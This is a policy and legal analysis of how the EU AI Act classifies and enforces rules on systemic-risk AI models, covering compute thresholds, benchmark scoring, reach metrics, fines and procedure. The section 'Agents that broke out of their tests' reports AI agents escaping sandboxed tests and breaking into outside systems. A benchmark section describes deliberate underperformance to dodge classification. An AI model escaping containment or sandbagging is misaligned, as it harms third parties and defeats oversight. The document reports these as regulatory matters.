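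In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, Article 52(2) lets a provider submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification to show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The article does not list these characteristics, but the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider can therefore try to show that its model lacks such capabilities, perhaps because an inefficient training run wasted much of the compute. It could also accept that the model has them but argue that they create no serious risk in this model. That is harder to show, because the model can by definition do a wide range of tasks. A filter in the provider's own chatbot would probably not help, because the filter is part of the system rather than the model.

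The provider carries the burden of proof, so if the evidence is evenly balanced, the Commission can reject the arguments and the model stays in the class.

This burden is harder to meet because the notification is often due before training ends, so the provider has to argue about a model it cannot yet test. It can offer results from smaller models of the same design and a forecast based on scaling laws, but both are weaker evidence than a test of the finished model. Article 52 does not specify whether the provider may add test results later, and it sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

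The article also does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission considers its arguments. Article 51 places a model in the top class as soon as it meets the condition, so the natural reading is that the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model until the Commission accepts those arguments. If filing arguments suspended these duties, companies would have a reason to file weak ones to gain time.

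Article 52 gives a provider that loses no clear way to try again. Only providers whose models the Commission has designated can request a reassessment, as described below. A model that entered the class through its compute could remain there long after other models have overtaken it, unless the Commission chooses to reconsider or raises the threshold for all models.

### How the Commission designates a model

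A highly capable model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations may already belong in the class, because Article 51(1)(a) covers any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. The duty to notify depends on the same condition, so a provider whose efficient model matches the most advanced ones should notify regardless of how much compute it used. But Article 51 names no benchmark or passing score, so a provider can honestly say it doesn't know whether its model qualifies. The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act.

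Designation avoids this difficulty because the Commission makes the decision itself. It must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the top class, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's parameters, the size and quality of its training data, and its training compute, cost and energy use. The Commission can also consider the types of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. According to Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Commission makes an overall assessment, so a model need not meet every criterion.

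The annex also covers a model's reach. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*). The Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users. Reaching 10,000 business users does not automatically put a model in the class, because the presumption applies to only one of the criteria.

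It is unclear whether a model's reach alone could justify a designation. Article 51(1)(b) suggests that it could, because it refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the top class. But the Act's definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and a popular model may be much less capable than the most advanced ones. A provider designated mainly for its number of customers could reasonably argue against the designation in the EU courts.

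The Commission can start a designation itself or act on a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must name a contact at the provider and give the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office then informs the Board and decides whether to use its powers to demand documents or evaluate the model. The panel has had this power only since 2 August 2026, when *Article 90* came into force.

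Once six months have passed since a designation, the provider may ask the Commission to reassess it. The request must contain objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. For example, the provider could show that several newer models have far overtaken its own. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

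The public list of systemic-risk models should eventually show part of how the Commission uses these powers. A model might be absent because its provider successfully contested the presumption, because the provider never notified the Commission, or because the entry would reveal a trade secret, such as the existence of an unreleased model. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish the arguments it accepts. The Commission's page on the article links to its guidelines but not to a list, and mentions no model that the Commission has designated or exempted, though there may be unpublished decisions.

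### Why the threshold misses more capable models

Training compute measures the work that went into making a model, but people can also use more compute each time they run it. This is called inference-time compute. Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem in 5% of its attempts. If a user lets it try 50 times, the chance of at least one correct program is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

The attempts must be independent, and the user must be able to recognise a correct program, for instance by running it. The model's training compute stays the same. A model can also reason at length before answering, or work as an agent that uses tools, stores notes and takes many steps.

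Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 if the model samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. The hundredfold gap is illustrative rather than measured, but even a few-fold gap would matter for a model just below the EU threshold. Neither that threshold nor the revoked American one imposed any duty based on the compute used to run a model.

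Inference-time compute undermines some uses of a training-compute threshold more than others. Extra inference improves the largest models too, so a small model that reasons for an hour may still be worse than a large one that does the same. Training compute may therefore still give roughly the right ranking for a law meant only to identify the most advanced models. It is less reliable for catching every model that could help someone make a weapon, because extra inference can make a smaller model dangerous enough without any change in its training. The regulator also cannot know at the time of training how much compute future users will use for inference.

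Developers can also get more capability from each training operation. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, note that capability depends greatly on the quality of the training data, which a count of operations does not measure. Distillation has a similar effect, because the student model's compute total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. Ansari adds that compression can fit abilities that once required a data centre into models that run on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can observe their use.

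In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite inference and distillation among their reasons for not using training compute alone. Like Heim and Koessler, they would use it, if at all, as a first filter. The EU's designation power fits that advice in principle, but the Commission needs a way to find models the filter misses.

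### Scoring capability directly

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose running a model on several public benchmarks, combining the results into one score, and comparing it with the score of a reference model that the enforcement authority chooses. A model that matches or beats the reference would count as having high-impact capabilities. They leave open whether the method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51, and the Centre does not necessarily share their views.

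The proposed benchmarks would be widely accepted, test different abilities, and be inexpensive and quick to run. As a guide, running one should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days. The proposed set covers general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and includes two benchmarks in which the model works as an agent on software or machine-learning tasks.

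Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the results using principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising many measurements with a few numbers. It works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The authority first makes a table of models and their benchmark results. It subtracts each benchmark's average from its results and divides by their spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered results does not dominate. The method then finds the weighted sum of the results that varies most between models, called the first principal component. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability.

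They tried this on 33 models and four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 69% of the variation and produced this formula, with each result entered as a fraction between 0 and 1:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The table applies it to three models. GPT-4o is the reference, which Hobbhahn and colleagues chose only for illustration.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
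|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 0.732 | 0.735 | 0.763 |
| GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions) | 0.359 | 0.439 | 0.551 |
| MATH, level 5 (its hardest problems) | 0.452 | 0.476 | 0.662 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 0.829 | 0.902 | 0.884 |
| Score | 0.52 | 0.99 | 1.83 |

For Llama, the calculation is 1.90 + 1.17 + 1.04 + 1.64 − 5.25, or about 0.5. The published score of 0.52 uses unrounded weights.

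Llama scores well below the reference, although Meta trained it with about four times the threshold compute. DeepSeek-V3 scores well above the reference. DeepSeek reported that the model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the short formula, a third of the threshold. If GPT-4o were the right reference, classifying by compute alone would have put both models in the wrong category.

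However, the result depends on the reference model. Nine of the 33 models match or beat GPT-4o, but only two match or beat OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that by July 2025 a more realistic reference would have been o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Their method ranks models, but the authority still has to decide how many count as the most advanced.

The order was fairly stable, with about 96% of pairs of models keeping the same order when any one benchmark was removed. But a small change in score could still change the classification of a model near the cutoff. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and less than two more percentage points on GPQA would have put it above. The four benchmarks contribute almost equally, so a plain average would give a similar order and be easier to explain to a provider or a judge.

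To reduce the cost, testing of weaker models could end after a single benchmark. In an illustrative version, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is not tested further. The others are tested on GPQA and MATH, with cutoffs of 40% and 45%, and only models that pass this stage go on to the expensive agent tests. Llama scores 35.9% on GPQA and 45.2% on MATH, so it fails only the first. The proposal does not make clear whether failing one is enough to end testing, which a legal rule would have to specify.

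### When benchmarks wear out or companies hold back

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark once the three most capable models come within one percentage point of the maximum. Under their formula, a perfect model would score 4.90, and the best of the 33 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, already scored 3.11. MATH and HumanEval accounted for less than a tenth of the gap between those scores. The study describes HumanEval as plausibly saturated, but the benchmark had not met the study's own definition because the three highest-scoring models got 94% to 97%. Mislabelled questions can put the real maximum below 100%, so the proposal would let the regulator lower the maximum used to judge saturation.

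The proposal recommends updating the benchmarks, the reference and the test instructions every six months. One of its own benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, shows why updates are needed. It tests models on fixing real software problems, and Epoch AI rated it as flawed in September 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 of its problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A regulator still using the original set a year after the study appeared would have been relying partly on those tests.

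A provider may also want a low score. DeepSeek-V3 would have fallen below GPT-4o if it had lost slightly over eight percentage points on each of the four benchmarks. A provider could train a model to answer some questions badly, or give it poor tools in an agent test. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and specify the test procedure in detail. The authority could keep some questions secret, and if it got a substantially better result using the provider's stated method, its result would replace the provider's.

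They also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would think less of the model. This incentive should be strongest for a company that advertises benchmark results, and weaker for one that sells a model privately or cares more about avoiding the duties of the top class. Bommasani and colleagues warn that letting companies alone decide whether a rule covers them can lead to widespread non-compliance, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York. The AI Office would therefore have to repeat at least some of the tests itself.

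The trial shows that an honest mistake can make a score badly misleading. DeepSeek-R1, a model built to reason at length, came 31st of the 33 with a score of −2.66 because it kept running out of its allowance of tokens before answering. In the table, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, also has 73% on MATH, far above GPT-4o's 48%, which is hard to believe. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing results statistically, and they call the trial a proof of concept with known failures, including R1's.

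The R1 case also shows how inference-time compute complicates testing. A test has to limit how long a model may reason, and a low limit makes some capable models look weak. The proposed procedure runs each question-and-answer benchmark only one to three times, averaging the results if there are several, so it would not measure what a model can achieve when a user takes the best of 50 attempts. That is acceptable for comparing models under equal conditions. To judge whether a particular model is dangerous, the AI Office would need to test it with more compute and on the danger in question, because a general score is a poor measure of, for example, skill in biology.

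### Counting the people who use a model

Röttger and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, describe harms that do not require an advanced model. A chatbot with a slight political bias may have little effect on any one user but could shift public debate if millions of people use it. The same applies to chatbots that repeat gender stereotypes, spread one country's cultural norms, or give false information about subjects such as climate change. The researchers think these harms are less severe than those feared from the most capable models but are almost certainly happening already.

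They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. Reading an article written by AI does not count. Every organisation that gives people access to a model, including companies that host other developers' open models, would report its number of users each month. It would count registered users who sent more than a set number of requests, or internet addresses that did so where a service needs no registration.

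Access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use a model, needs separate treatment. Suppose a developer's chatbot has 1.2 million users in the EU and its API has 4,000 customers, one of which runs an app with 600,000 users. If the regulator counted only chatbot users and API customers, it would find 1,204,000 users and miss nearly everyone using the app. Röttger and colleagues would have the app's operator report too, which would bring the total to 1,804,000. People who use both services would be counted twice, but the researchers expect the effect to be negligible.

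Röttger and colleagues reject public measures such as download counts and internet searches because these do not show how many people in the EU use a model in a given month. Surveys would not work well either, because most ChatGPT users do not know which model is answering them. Only organisations with more than a certain number of users, probably in the thousands, would have to report, and they expect hundreds to qualify. A model's reach would be relevant to its classification only once the model had millions of users. The authority could set the exact figures by first collecting reports for several months without attaching any consequences to them. Röttger and colleagues do not say whether the AI Act allows the Commission to require such reports.

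The suggested level is far from the Act's presumption, even allowing for the difference between businesses and individuals. The annex counts the business users to whom a model is available, so a provider can pass 10,000 even if none of them uses the model much. The presumption could therefore apply to many ordinary commercial models and give the Commission little help in choosing among them. The Commission can amend the presumption by delegated act.

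Benchmark saturation and deliberate underperformance do not affect a user count, but companies could still distort it. The study counts each version of a model separately. A company that releases new versions often and spreads its users among them could keep every version below the trigger, even if all of them had the same bias. The authority would need a rule for adding up users across versions. It would also need a faster way to end a designation than the Act provides. Röttger and colleagues expect a model's status to require regular, perhaps monthly, review as its use changes, but a designated provider must wait six months to request a review.

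The duties of the top class also address bias imperfectly. Protecting a model's parameters from theft, for example, does not make its answers fairer. Röttger and colleagues reply that providers can include bias in their general risk assessments, although the draft code of practice they examined treated bias as secondary. They acknowledge that a reach test would need different expertise and could divert attention from the most capable models.

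### Regulating developers instead of models

Another proposal is to regulate the companies that build advanced AI instead of classifying each model. A law could, for instance, place duties on any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research and development. Those duties would cover all the company's models, including small distilled models and models used only internally. The company could not escape them by using less compute for training and more for inference. This approach also suits company-wide duties, such as protecting computers from intruders or giving employees a safe way to report concerns. The regulator would have to identify a few companies rather than rule on every new release.

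Bommasani and colleagues consider general developer-level thresholds undesirable because small organisations, such as DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. They say that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be relatively small by some ordinary measures of size, such as the number of employees. Thresholds based on these measures would cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Revenue tests, which some US state laws use, can have similar faults if they count a company's whole business.

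This reply is strongest against measures such as headcount and total revenue. A test based only on AI development spending would exclude a supermarket chain trying out a chatbot and include a company with few employees and very large training runs. However, the regulator would have to audit research budgets, and companies would dispute which expenses count. The test would still miss a small company that cheaply distils a strong model from someone else's, so a law based on spending would also need a power to designate exceptions.

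## Enforcing the classification in the European Union

The AI Act attaches duties to models rather than companies, so a single new training run can add to a provider's obligations. For any general-purpose model, the provider must normally keep technical documentation, tell the companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for a systemic-risk model. As Arab 48 summarises them, the provider must:

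- test the model, including through organised attempts to find its weaknesses and misuse it;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyber-attack.

These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

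### The Code of Practice as evidence

Duties this broad leave room for argument about how much testing or protection is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025, describes in more detail what providers should do. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security is only for providers of systemic-risk models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it.

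The Code is voluntary. A signatory can answer an official's question by showing that it followed the Code, while a company that has not signed must show in some other way that it meets its duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, officials judge even companies that have not signed against the Code.

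A company that signs the Code gives the Commission a written promise that officials can compare with its conduct, but signing does not prove compliance. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Act does not specify whether they should lower the fine, but a company that kept most of its promises could expect more leniency than one that signed and did nothing.

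### From informal talks to a formal request

Suppose a company launched a model in 2026 and says that training took 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. An employee who believes the true figure was 3 × 10^25 can report this through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which covers both AI models and AI systems. Companies that build on the model have a separate channel for reporting its provider. A rival developer that doubted the figure would have to write to the Office in some other way, because the general complaint tool covers only AI systems.

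The AI Office would probably start with a technical compliance dialogue, an informal exchange between its staff and the company's staff. It calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and plans to use formal powers when dialogue is not enough. The company might resolve the discrepancy quickly, for example by showing that the employee had included failed experiments that do not count.

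Officials who rely on dialogue get only what a company is willing to give. In May 2026, before the Commission had any enforcement powers, CNA's *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access with the company.

If the company's explanation is unconvincing, the Commission can make a formal request under Article 91 of the AI Act. It may ask for the documentation the company must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance, which here would include utilisation logs and cloud bills. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a time limit, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for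 what they send.

The AI Office gave its first requests to model providers the title "Simple request for information", which could mislead a provider into thinking that an answer is optional. For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the Act distinguishes a simple request, which a company need not answer, from a request by formal decision, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. The provider "shall supply" the information, and the Commission can fine it for failing to do so.

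### Evaluating the model

Under Article 92, in the European Commission's text, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the Board of member states if the provider's information is insufficient to assess its compliance. This is the only ground for evaluating a model outside the top class. If a model poses systemic risk, the Office can also evaluate it to investigate that risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel, even if the provider has answered every question. Classification therefore also affects how easily officials can examine a model. In the example, the company denies that its model is in the top class, so the Office could evaluate it only on the ground that the company's information is insufficient.

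The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the enforcement procedure. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates the regulation's entry into force to 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began. When the Commission demands access to a model, its decision must specify the technical means, the components of the model, the conditions and the time limit. The Commission may ask for access through an API, or to the source code, the weights (the model's parameters) and the servers that host the model. This can include every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, so a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests.

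With the weights, an official could count the parameters independently, but would still need the training records to learn the number of tokens.

The Commission may require the provider to turn off logging of the tests to the extent needed to keep them valid and confidential. From the logs, the provider could learn the questions and train the model on them. But companies also use logs to detect intruders, and each additional person with access to the weights increases the risk of theft.

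CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, raised this concern before the rules were final. Its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) asked for stronger protection of "model integrity and security" and of companies' rights of defence. The final rules require outside experts to commit to keeping what they learn confidential and to maintaining security protocols throughout their appointment.

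The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel as experts directly, or find others through an open call or a procurement procedure. It must consider any contract an expert has had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. A provider may object to an expert. The Commission may, but need not, end the appointment if circumstances have changed, security has lapsed, or the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

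### Measures up to withdrawal

Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set out the general duties and the rules on representatives for foreign providers. It can also request measures to reduce risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level. Finally, it can request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request.

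Article 93 does not mention Article 55, which leaves a gap for the top class, systemic-risk models. The Commission can request a copyright policy from a provider that has none, but it apparently cannot request a risk assessment in the same way if the provider of a systemic-risk model has never assessed its risks. It would have to either evaluate the model and find a serious concern, restrict the model's availability, or fine the provider for the breach.

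During talks with the AI Office, a provider of a systemic-risk model can also offer to reduce a risk. The Commission may make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A binding offer could reduce the risk sooner than a long case would, but other providers would learn less about what the Act requires.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings. The Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. The measures can include keeping the model off the market.

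A provider might argue that the Commission could not give itself this power in an implementing regulation, because Article 101 authorises it to adopt only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only lets it do so sooner.

### The right to be heard

The Commission can request information, evaluate a model and request measures without opening formal proceedings. It opens proceedings when it is considering a fine. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow the provider to respond.

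The provider gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, not counting annexes of evidence. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons. Three weeks is short for a dispute over months of training logs, though the provider will usually have already answered questions about the same records. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* also lists Article 94, which gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance law. These require the Commission to state the exact grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is urgent, hear the provider first.

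After the Commission sends a provider its preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the file. It receives the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the rest without redactions, and they may not show it to their client. Even they may not see internal documents of the Commission, the Board or the scientific panel. A provider that disputes its classification may therefore be unable to read the panel's internal discussion of its model.

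If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by decision. It can reopen the case if the decision was based on misleading information, if the provider breaks a binding commitment, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the breach if it was a continuing one. If the company in the example notifies the Commission in March 2027, and its failure to notify counts as a continuing breach until then, the deadline would be March 2032. A request for information in 2030 would restart the five-year period, but the final deadline would be March 2037, extended by any time the case spent before the Court of Justice. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it.

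### How large a fine can be

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table shows this cap for the company in the example and for a much larger one.

| | Turnover of €40 billion | Turnover of €200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover | €1.2 billion | €6 million |
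| Fixed amount | €15 million | €15 million |
| Highest possible fine | €1.2 billion | €15 million |
| Share of turnover | 3% | 7.5% |

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount applies to any provider with a turnover below €500 million, so the maximum is proportionally heavier for small companies. A developer with €10 million in sales could in theory be fined more than its annual turnover, although fines must be proportionate and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. For a company with €40 billion in sales, the maximum is €1.2 billion, or about 11 days' sales. An order to withdraw its main model from the EU could cost it more.

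The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. This would be hard to prove if the provider had honestly estimated its training compute to within the permitted 30%, and easier if it had left out all its fine-tuning, since the Commission's guidelines say that fine-tuning counts.

In the example, the company could face a fine for failing to notify. If it repeated the false figure in reply to a formal request, it would commit a second breach by supplying incorrect information. Article 101 does not make clear whether the Commission could impose the maximum fine for each breach.

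The article mentions "periodic penalty payments", which in other fields of EU law increase with each day that a company refuses to comply. But the article sets no amount or conditions for these payments, so the Commission probably cannot use them against model providers. A single capped fine may do little to persuade a wealthy company to hand over a model's weights, although the Commission could also restrict the model.

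### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which seems less likely because that was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm works with providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Virkkunen confirmed the Commission was using its new powers for the first time.

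According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, including how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

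The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal dialogues. The companies had to supply the summary and explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. Arab 48 had linked the figure of more than 30 companies to requests about safety and security, but according to Mondaq, those companies received the requests about copyright and training data.

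Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their Article 55 duties. The AI Office must therefore have had at least a working list of these providers, although the Commission's page on Article 52 had no public list of the models. Neither Mätzler nor Mondaq mentions a question about training compute. The Office seems to have begun by asking how providers meet their duties rather than whether they had classified their models correctly. This was a reasonable priority after the summer's security incidents, but it does little to find providers that failed to notify the Commission.

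### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, the agents had used a previously unknown flaw in internal software. Anthropic then reported that its model Claude had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured a supposedly simulated environment and left it connected to the internet.

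Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen, speaking at the scientific panel's special meeting on 9 October, also cited cases at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that test models. The same day, dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported that she had named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of Commission requests, and that several Chinese companies had received binding requests too.

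Five days later, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent the two American companies requests about the incidents because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Office had promised to proceed in this order, using its formal powers once voluntary information proved inadequate.

Press accounts do not clearly separate these requests from those in August. In October, Virkkunen described them as covering security, external evaluation and monitoring, which closely matches the August questions on safety. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests, which would fit one in August and another in October. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. It received the replies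 on 24 November.

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month, though the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. No later report of a formal investigation or a fine appears to be public. Opening proceedings would show that the Commission was considering a fine, but would not establish a breach.

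### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied in these cases. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes the passages that support this argument. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Under Recital 97, the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover those used before market release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities". Article 2(8) also excludes testing before release, except in real-world conditions.

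A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase. But the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

This answer is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others, and failing to stop a model from breaking into a server is not supplying it. The official's reading would also prevent developers from knowing in advance whether the Act covered a test, because that would depend on whether something went wrong. The reading fits the exemption's purpose better than it fits the Act's wording. Lawmakers can leave research alone because it stays in the laboratory, but that reason no longer applies when a model attacks outsiders during an experiment. The exception for real-world testing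 also supports the official's reading, although it seems to be about planned trials rather than accidents.

The Commission has better arguments. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Virkkunen also says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The duty to notify supports her reading because it can arise before training ends. That would be odd if none of the rules on models applied until release.

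The companies could answer that the duty to notify only prepares for a future sale. They could add that Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and that under Recital 97 a model still used only for research is not yet a general-purpose model. This argument is stronger for a purely experimental model than for one already on sale. If the escaped agents ran on a model already available to EU customers, its provider could not rely on a pre-release exemption. The Commission should therefore establish which models took part and when each reached the market.

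OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to an earlier Euractiv report. This suggests the company thought the Act might apply, but a cautious company could notify the EU without conceding that it does. Only the EU courts can settle the question. If they accept the narrow reading, the Commission could learn of a very large model during training and still have no power under the Act to make its provider test it safely.

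### Models released before August 2025

The Commission also has to check when each model came onto the market. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have a grace period until August 2027, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* also describes. The Commission may therefore be able to act today against one of a company's models but not against an older one.

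This transition covers many of the models that outsiders know to be above the threshold. Epoch AI's list of such models ends in mid-2025, so most of those sold in the EU probably reached the market in time to qualify. Providers may have withdrawn many of them by August 2027, so the delay matters more for models still in use then and for open models, whose downloaded copies a developer cannot recall.

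Providers may also disagree with the Commission about when an old model becomes a new one. If a company keeps improving a model it first sold in 2024, it may want to count the result as the same model until August 2027. The Commission could ask how much the extra training changed the model, but its one-third rule applies to companies that modify another provider's model.

### Pressure from the United States

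The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers. Many of the most advanced models come from American companies. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms, and Bloomberg reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with Washington.

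The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, provides a precedent. *EU queries Apple and Google over financial scam prevention measures*, an AFP report published by The Sun Malaysia in September 2025, described Trump's threats to retaliate over that law and the US State Department's charge that EU rules amounted to censorship. EU officials denied singling out American companies and pointed to their investigation of the Chinese platform AliExpress. Some of the law's supporters complained that the Commission was taking too long to finish investigating X, Elon Musk's platform. The Commission can similarly defend its AI requests by pointing out that some went to Chinese developers.

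Civil-society groups have also pushed for stricter enforcement. In November they urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

No public evidence shows that American pressure has changed a decision under the AI Act. Bloomberg gives no reason why the investigations might wait until January, and officials had received the companies' replies only ten days before its report. Political influence would be hard to detect because the Act sets no deadline for opening proceedings, and the Commission can keep asking questions for months without explaining why it has not opened any.

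## Bodies outside the European Union

The US federal government, three American states and South Korea have used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. They gave the work of revising, checking and enforcing it to very different bodies, including an emergency-management office and a financial regulator. Britain and China have no compute threshold.

| Jurisdiction | Who sets the number | Who revises it | Who checks developers | Who punishes |
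|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, October 2023 to January 2025 | The president, provisionally | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, from companies' reports | Federal prosecutors |
| US federal, now | Nobody | Nobody | A federal centre tests models by agreement | Nobody |
| California | Legislature | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports | Attorney General, in court |
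| New York, from 2027 | Legislature | Legislature, on a state office's advice | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; the office for missing filings |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Legislature | Legislature, on a state agency's advice | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General; private auditors from 2028 | Attorney General; the agency for missing filings |
| South Korea | Presidential decree, with further criteria from the science minister | The same | Ministry of Science and ICT | The same ministry |
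| United Kingdom | Nobody | Nobody | AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | Nobody |
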